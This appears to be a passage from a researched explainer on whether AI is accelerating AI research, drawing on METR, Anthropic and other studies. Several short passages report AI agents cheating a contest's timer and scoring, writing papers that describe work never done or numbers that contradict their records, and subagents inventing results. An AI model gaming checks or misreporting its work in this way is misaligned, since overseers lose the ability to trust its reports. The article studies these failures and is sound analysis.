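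Cunningham and colleagues reply that AI systems could help design future training environments. This is plausible for programming, where a system can write a task, attempt it many times and run tests to see which attempts succeeded. It is harder where answers can't be checked automatically, because a model that grades its own work can reinforce its mistakes. Much of AI research can be checked automatically, because a computer can measure whether a change makes a model train faster.

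A shortage of data is therefore more likely to hold back AI in the rest of the economy than to stop the loop in AI research. Such a shortage could be one cause of the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Better algorithms may also reduce the need for data. According to a study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that models learn as much as if they had more text.

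Producing data automatically also uses computing power. Denain and Wu count synthetic data as part of research computing, so a laboratory that replaces its human experts with AI systems may ease its shortage of data but worsen its shortage of computing power. The size of either effect is unclear, because there are hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data.

### The months needed to train a model

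Many rounds of the loop also require a new model, and pre-training a leading one can take several months. If each generation took two months to train, there could be at most six a year, however quickly researchers found improvements.

In Forethought's essay, Eth and Davidson point out that some improvements need no long training run, such as better prompts or better software around an existing model. Developers can also use part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner. In one example, a 30-fold gain in efficiency lets a developer train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes two thirds as long as the one before, the total would stay under six months however many runs there were. If each takes 90 per cent as long, the total would stay under 20 months.

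A 30-fold gain is about 4.9 doublings. In this example, 1.6 of them go to shortening the runs, which leaves 3.3 for making the model more capable. If only the gain in capability strengthened the next round of research, r would have to exceed about 1.5 instead of one. That threshold would fall if lower running costs also provided more AI researchers.

Training time can't shrink to nothing either, because each step depends on earlier ones, and developers also need time to test and deploy each model. Long training runs are partly a choice, though, and Eth and Davidson expect companies to choose shorter ones when a model would soon be out of date. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an acceleration rather than prevent it. Burtsev's model supports this conclusion. With a reproduction number of 1.2, if shorter training runs cut the delay between generations from six months to one,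 a small lead would grow almost ninefold a year instead of 1.44-fold.

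## What do controlled tests show about AI systems doing research?

Even with more chips and data, the feedback loop would continue only if AI systems could do the research. Several groups have tested whether they can by giving them a set problem, a budget and a fixed way of judging the result. The systems can already beat people at some tasks where a computer scores every attempt, but they have done much worse on open-ended questions, which few tests have covered.

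### Making a program train faster

NanoGPT, the small language model that Trammell suggested for experiments with groups of agents, is also the subject of a public contest. Contestants rewrite a training program so that the model reaches a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 records. AI agents produced four of the recent records, according to an April 2026 note by METR.

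In July 2026, METR compared what people and AI agents achieve in this contest for the same money. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records took about 140 hours in total and brought a combined improvement of 9.8 per cent. METR used an AI model to estimate the hours behind the other records from their code, then raised those estimates by 58 per cent because the model's figures for the six records were too low. On this basis, a 1 per cent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

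METR then let six AI models work alone for up to five days, with up to $10,000 each for experiments and running costs. The models started from a record training time of about 86 seconds, set in March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran the programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. If both spent their full budgets, each percentage point cost about $10,000 for GPT-5.5 and $6,700 for Claude Opus 4.8, several times the cost for humans.

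AI systems did better than people at small budgets. METR defines an "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which a person and an AI system make equal progress. AI is cheaper below the horizon, and people are cheaper above it. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. At the human rate, $3,300 buys about 1.3 per cent progress, so Opus 4.8 made most of its progress in the first third of its budget and very little after that.

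These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what people would spend to achieve a 1 per cent improvement. If it were $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if it were $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR thinks it has probably underestimated human effort, partly because one contributor had spent about 500 more hours thinking and talking about ideas. The agents were wasteful, with experiments making up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR expects that a better set-up would make them cheaper but wouldn't raise the best speed they reached.

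The contest's maintainer would accept about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas, but these account for only 50 to 60 per cent of the speed-up. He praised GPT-5.5 for reorganising how the program loads its data, and described most of the other changes as "fiddling with knobs" that would be less useful for other models. He rejected some as too brittle, such as stopping the training as soon as a single check reached the target. In earlier versions of the test, agents had tried to cheat more directly, so METR put the timer and the scoring out of their reach.

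The human record also gives evidence of how quickly research gets harder. As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the labour needed for each 1 per cent improvement stayed about the same, which implies a β near zero in the growth equation. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Early in the contest, each 1 per cent cost only about $200, because contributors could borrow techniques that others had already invented. One of the two contributors said that the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power, but this may be true only of a model that trains in under two minutes.

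A test by Anthropic seems to show far greater ability. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks Claude to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

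The gap between 52-fold and 1.5 per cent comes largely from the starting point. Anthropic's code evidently left much room for improvement, whereas NanoGPT's contestants had already found most of the easy gains. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real-world training speed-up and puts more weight on the comparison between models, which shows very rapid progress at this kind of task. The human figure covers only one working day, and METR notes that agents have tended to beat people at small budgets and fall behind at larger ones. NanoGPT is therefore the better guide to work at the frontier, where people have already worked extensively on the problem. But The Decoder, in *METR introduces a new metric*, notes that METR's runs did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

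### Searching for training methods

AI agents can also use automatic scores to search for new ways of training a model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs). Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem and shared their results. Each copy proposed a method, trained the model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours. For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had not seen.

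For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety research. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people were at a disadvantage because they had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing its score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winning method is. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison of ability.

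The result is stronger evidence about cost. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the chips for experiments, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. When trials are cheap and the score is reliable, many ordinary guesses can achieve as much as a few very good ones. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their final scores, which fits this explanation.

Another experiment comes close to the feedback loop, because an AI system was improving a slightly more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten problems. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The comparison covers only those ten problems, and improving a model's behaviour is different from making it more capable.

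Anthropic reports an even larger gap between agents and people in research on using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23 per cent of the performance lost by using a weak supervisor. Agents recovered 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

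### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no score that an agent can try to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such questions with a method called shadow evaluation. The researchers gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so it couldn't look up the answer. They then asked the paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

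Kirgis and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them, and the other concerned detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Claude had six days for each question, $3,000 for its running costs, a separate budget for chips, and internet access. The authors scored the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

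The agents handled the practical work well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and humans had to fix only one software fault. Of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand, nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The authors also found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

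The agent ran into trouble when it had to test those hypotheses properly. In the persona project, it planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five hours because of some basic positive results. In the other project, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours after small experiments, then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. One of the paper's authors called this inference "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail.

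An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. A reviewer that could recognise good research might help train better agents, but this one read only bad papers, so it may reject everything.

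Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether the first set-up had caused the poor result. Unlike the first agent, this one spent its money too quickly. It used up its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the best one. It did find realistic data, but again produced no original contribution.

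The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the team's leading members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. Bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the AI reviewer also rejected the papers and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit. A more serious limitation is that the agents had days for questions that took people months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since the agents didn't use all the time they had.

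### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tested one part of research judgement, choosing what to do next. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when a researcher took an unproductive detour. It gave various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. Proposals from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, were judged better 51 per cent of the time, and those from Mythos Preview were judged better 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

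Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' proposals beat it only about 20 per cent of the time. If that figure also applies to Mythos Preview, the model would match the researchers overall only if they went wrong in about two thirds of their decisions.

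The improvement between models is more informative but also uncertain, because with 129 cases, chance alone could move each percentage by about eight points in either direction. The judge was also a Claude model and may favour proposals that resemble its own. Even so, the test suggests that AI could help researchers notice when they are going astray, which requires less skill than directing a whole project.

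### People working with AI

AI systems that can't do research alone may still make researchers faster. METR tested this kind of help in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent), but the developers believed that AI had made them faster.

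The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much, but it still shows that people can misjudge even whether AI is speeding them up. In METR's May 2026 survey, respondents estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the measure. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

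METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Its February 2026 update reports that tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and 4 per cent less for the new developers (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include the possibility of a small slowdown.

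METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore missed much of the work where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people are willing to work without it, which makes its effect harder to measure. Both trials concerned ordinary software development, which is only part of AI research.

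### What automatic scores leave out

Automatic scores can overstate the value of AI systems' work even in programming. According to a March 2026 post in METR's *Notes*, software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The tests check whether the code works, but developers also need to be able to understand and maintain it.

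Without a reliable score, it can be hard to tell whether AI has done the research at all. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) gave nine agents 15 unpublished research problems from scientists at US national laboratories, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. None of the 135 papers they produced met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agents hadn't done or gave numbers that contradicted the agents' own records. The magazine Inc. Russia reports that 11 of the 15 papers by the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, passed this check, although GPT-6 Astra was also the judge.

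Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant attempt to mislead in their runs. Some subordinate agents invented or misreported results, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five cases. Honest reporting may therefore depend partly on how much checking the set-up includes. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on hard-to-judge questions could get through such checks, convincing both people and AI reviewers while still containing serious systematic mistakes. An AI laboratory that built on such results might overestimate how fast it was progressing.

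*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents that each wrote one study over twelve weeks, mostly on small language models. In a blind comparison with recent papers by people, the agents' studies scored higher for rigour and clarity. But only 20 per cent of them introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of the human papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*. AI reviewers caught errors more reliably when they could run the code than when they only read the text.

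How much this gap matters for the feedback loop depends on what AI progress consists of. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents that are good at scored tasks could speed up most of the work, though the need for human judgement in the rest would limit the speed-up. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. The NanoGPT study gives some reason for caution about Anthropic's argument, because its agents ran out of good ideas even though every attempt was scored.

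All of these tests are small or have an imperfect judge. The NanoGPT study ran each of six models once on a single problem, and the shadow evaluations covered only two papers because experts need days to grade each result. Larger studies can save that time by using an AI judge, as Welleck's study did for its 135 papers. Inc. Russia reports that scientists who checked that judge's verdicts on scientific quality agreed with only about two thirds of them.

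## Is AI already speeding up AI development?

In autumn 2026, METR studied from inside Anthropic whether the whole company was developing AI faster than before, which tests of single tasks can't show. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had until October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. The evidence for the speed-up is much stronger than the evidence for its cause. The pace could also double even if the feedback loop were too weak to sustain itself.

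### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on work its staff did at the company between 12 August and 29 October, when they held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents, according to a list from METR that the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

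METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's chart shows a recent trend of about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the change.

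METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval. METR thinks the current pace is around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if it were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that rate. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and the METR staff who worked on the project did not all agree.

Some of the evidence comes from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a document describing the model's capabilities and risks, Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

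The result also depends on how one analyses the scores. The table includes two checks by METR, taken from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and an alternative reading of METR's chart from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026).

| Analysis | Current pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
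| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| dprkay, a one-time jump followed by a steeper trend | 1.63 after the jump |

METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do, in which case 1.4 would be too low.

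In dprkay's version, the one-time jump comes with Mythos, a new family of models larger than Opus, previously Anthropic's largest. A company can't repeat that kind of gain every few months, so on this reading less of the acceleration would continue. METR's data count against a jump with no change in the trend afterwards. But with so few models, it is hard to distinguish a jump combined with a moderately steeper trend from a much steeper trend alone.

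"Twice as fast" here means that the AECI rises by twice as many points a year, but a point near the top of the scale need not represent the same gain in usefulness as one lower down. METR acknowledges that the index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, where AI improves fastest, and that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look too large. But METR also saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects.

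### Is AI the cause?

METR, which had data on Anthropic's training compute, is confident that faster growth in that compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute could still have contributed to progress. For example, if larger training runs added 7 of the 15 points a year before October 2025 and have added 7 points a year since, they contributed throughout but can't explain why the total rose to 29 points a year.

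In this example, everything other than training compute used to add 8 points a year and now adds 22, nearly three times as much. The acceleration outside training compute must therefore be larger than the headline figure. This is partly why METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely. Because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on growing computing power, Anthropic would probably have needed a remarkable increase in its other inputs to achieve one.

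METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from AI. If Anthropic is now progressing 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the earlier one. METR stresses that the share is very uncertain. It also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

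The AI systems mostly assisted researchers. Anthropic's staff told METR that this help had sped up their research much more than fully autonomous AI work had, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised the report as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The speed-up is therefore not evidence that Anthropic could do without its researchers.

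Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR's share for AI is too high because it leaves out the computing power used for research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more chips for experiments. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its research computing, progress doubles, but labour accounts for only 55 per cent of that doubling. Applied to METR's 80 per cent, this would cut AI labour's share to 44 per cent. Tadepalli himself concludes that the share falls below half, and he says this doesn't depend on the exact formula.

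His argument starts from an incentive, and Anthropic may have expanded its research computing more slowly than he assumes. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made them more useful, one could also credit AI with those chips. But the distinction matters for a loop that has to sustain itself, because extra chips are an outside input. On Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour with fixed research computing makes software progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

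Another explanation does not involve AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts, the pseudonymous writer responds to METR's report by pointing out that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI also started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. OpenAI trained these models with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody attributed that speed-up to coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

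This explanation fits the start of the acceleration well and is consistent with METR's view that other causes were important in late 2025. It also fits the lower estimate of 1.4 if part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up. It fits less well if the pace has kept rising during 2026, because the benefit nostalgebraist describes would change the slope only once. METR saw some evidence of a further rise, but a year of data from one company is too little to separate the two causes.

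### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the removed material. METR writes that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

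The redactions matter most for judging whether progress will continue. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months. This bears on the dispute over whether computing power would halt the loop, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes, so outsiders can't tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusion. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its final view.

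thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it. The redactions could therefore be hiding reasons for doubt as well as reasons for concern.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

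Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. The public version described the speed-up from AI as large but less than twofold. The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

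In September, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained doubling of pace. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated in that card a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This is consistent with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which was based on data that included later models. The two organisations differ mainly in how they describe an uncertain number close to two.

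The description matters because Anthropic ties safety commitments to it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, went further, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed. Because the index has such a wide interval, it is a poor basis for a rule that depends on one exact value.

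### Code, surveys and work that AI "leads"

AI companies have mostly published other kinds of figures, which are easier to collect but don't measure progress. Anthropic, for example, reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The first figure can be high even if engineers spend as long checking Claude's code as they would have spent writing it themselves, and so get no more done. The second goes up if the code is merely longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

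The eightfold figure may still be informative. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much research it implies, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. All the standard economic models that Kwa (2026) considered imply that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic achieves. In a simple version, code and work that has not changed count equally towards a researcher's output, and output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. If half of the new code is padding, the true increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles. Not all of Kwa's colleagues at METR accept his assumptions or conclusion.

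Staff estimates are higher still. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR considers these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and faster individuals don't make the whole company equally fast.

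Under Greenblatt's formula, making labour 12 times as productive while research computing stayed the same would make software progress only about four times as fast. The gain is smaller still if a project has to wait for a long training run or a senior researcher's decision. People may also overestimate how much AI speeds them up because they assume they would have attempted all the same tasks without it, when many of those tasks are worth doing only because AI makes them easy.

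In a May 2026 review, METR had already found that such a survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier trials had also shown that people judge their own speed-up badly. A survey can still show the direction of change if the same people answer the same question about successive models, but informal polls may not meet that condition.

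Anthropic's most recent measure is the share of research work that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The company used its own models to rate the work, and put the share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. This share can rise without research getting any faster. Suppose people lead 100 pieces of work, and Claude starts leading 35 more that nobody would otherwise have done. Claude then leads 26 per cent of the total, but the original 100 take as long as before. The same share would be much more significant if the 35 included the company's most important experiments.

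OpenAI's figures have similar limits. In July, OpenAI reported 100-fold growth in the share of its research computing used for AI coding, but this measures research input, not output. In September, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. None of this gives a rate of progress to compare with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

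### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

In September 2026, before METR's assessment, Cunningham and colleagues calibrated their model to estimate how far the loop was from the threshold for lasting acceleration. They combined three elasticities, one for each step of the loop: how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and how much algorithms improve when research effort rises. Given their estimates for the other two steps, the loop reaches the threshold only if research effort rises by about 15 per cent for each additional ECI point.

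They put the observed figure at about 9 per cent per point, based on a fourfold uplift to research while the index rose by 16 points. That is two doublings, or one every eight points. At the required 15 per cent per point, research effort would double every five points, and the uplift over 16 points would be ninefold. Measured in doublings, the loop has about three fifths of the strength it needs.

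In a loop at three fifths of the threshold, each gain in algorithms produces a further gain 0.6 times as large, then another 0.36 times the size of the original, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 times the original gain. If the supply of chips and researchers kept growing steadily, progress could eventually be about two and a half times as fast as without the feedback. A loop below the threshold could therefore produce a doubling of pace like the one METR found.

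The 9 per cent figure is probably the least secure part of the calibration. If the fourfold uplift describes researchers' productivity, research effort rose less than fourfold, because experimental compute didn't grow with it. On Greenblatt's formula, four times the labour gives only 2.1 times the effort, or about 5 per cent per point. The threshold is uncertain too, because it depends on r, the return to research. If r were 60 per cent higher than Cunningham and colleagues assume, the threshold would fall to about 9 per cent and the loop would already have reached it. Forethought's range for r on fixed hardware, 0.5 to 2, is wider than that.

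METR's assessment provides a rough check that doesn't rely on self-reported productivity. In the earlier example, progress from sources other than training compute rose from 8 to 22 points a year. With λ at 0.6, that increase requires a 5.4-fold rise in research effort, on top of the growth needed to maintain the old pace. Spread over the 29 points that Anthropic gained in the year, research effort rose by about 6 per cent per point, or about 9 per cent if λ is 0.4. AI's contribution is smaller if it caused only part of the rise.

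All of these figures are below 15 per cent, so METR's finding doesn't overturn the conclusion that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, though it does make it harder to believe that the feedback is negligible. The conversion is crude, because it assumes how much training compute contributed and treats a point on Anthropic's index as equal to a point on Epoch AI's. If METR is right that Anthropic has seen no strong diminishing returns, r may be higher than past estimates, which would lower the threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for METR's claim.

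In his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, argued that the feedback loop is weak. He reasoned that if AI were already driving a runaway acceleration, it should be visible in the results, and he read OpenAI's scores on real research tasks as flat. The ECI, an industry-wide index, gives his view some support. As nostalgebraist points out, the leading ECI score began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and has risen at a roughly constant rate since. It did not speed up again when coding agents became useful.

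One reply is that the public sees progress late. thezvi concedes that released models alone can support a case for a single jump with Mythos and no other change in pace. He thinks the case fails once unreleased models are included, and Naam wrote before METR had published any data on those models. Scores on a set of research tasks can also stay flat while AI speeds up the people who do such tasks, since METR found that most of the benefit at Anthropic came from assistance.

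These replies weaken the claim that nothing has changed, but they don't show that the loop has passed the threshold. A doubling at one company also doesn't have to mean a doubling for the industry. While Anthropic was behind OpenAI, it could speed up without raising the leading score. nostalgebraist thinks that Anthropic has now caught up and sets the pace. If so, the industry's leading score should soon start to rise by about 29 points a year. If the rate stays near 15, catching up will look like the better explanation for much of what METR measured.

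## How far can AI speed up sciences that depend on experiments?

Research at an AI company happens almost entirely on computers. In most other sciences, somebody has to grow cells, heat a powder or wait to see whether patients recover, and faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait. The best-known attempt to work out what AI could still achieve in those sciences is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

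Amodei imagines millions of copies of an AI system, each smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. They have no bodies, but they can control laboratory robots or tell people which experiments to run. He expects five things to slow or limit their work. Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Legal and ethical rules slow work down, as do people's habits. The fifth constraint is physical law, which Amodei thinks intelligence can't get around, though he expects it to find ways around most of the others eventually.

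### Ten times faster, but not a hundred

Despite these limits, Amodei guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He argues that more than half of past progress came from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. He thinks cleverer researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

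The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. For much of that time nobody knew what the sequences did, and experiments confirmed only in 2007 that they protect bacteria against viruses. Some of the delay came from laboratory work that people hadn't done yet. The example also benefits from hindsight, because nobody keeps a list of the connections that seemed equally promising and led nowhere. People who make repeated discoveries often have the best-equipped laboratories as well as the best ideas.

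Amodei is "very skeptical" that biology could make 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10. These views are compatible if experiments take a fixed amount of time but many projects can run in parallel. Suppose a project needs ten rounds of experiments, each with three months in the laboratory and nine months of analysis and planning. Making the analysis and planning instant would cut the project from ten years to two and a half, a fourfold speedup. To finish in one year, the researchers must also learn enough from each round to need only four. Amodei's tenfold claim therefore depends on better judgement about experiments at least as much as on speed.

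### Thirteen years from target to medicine

Drug development is a good test of the claim because its stages are well documented. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) estimated how long each stage takes and how often projects pass it. The estimates are old and individual drugs vary widely, but the figures show which stages take the most time.

| Stage | Years | Share of projects that succeed |
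|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 1.0 | 80% |
| Turning it into a promising lead | 1.5 | 75% |
| Improving the lead | 2.0 | 85% |
| Safety tests before human trials | 1.0 | 69% |
| Phase 1 trials (mainly safety) | 1.5 | 54% |
| Phase 2 trials (first evidence of benefit) | 2.5 | 34% |
| Phase 3 trials (large-scale confirmation) | 2.5 | 70% |
| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 91% |

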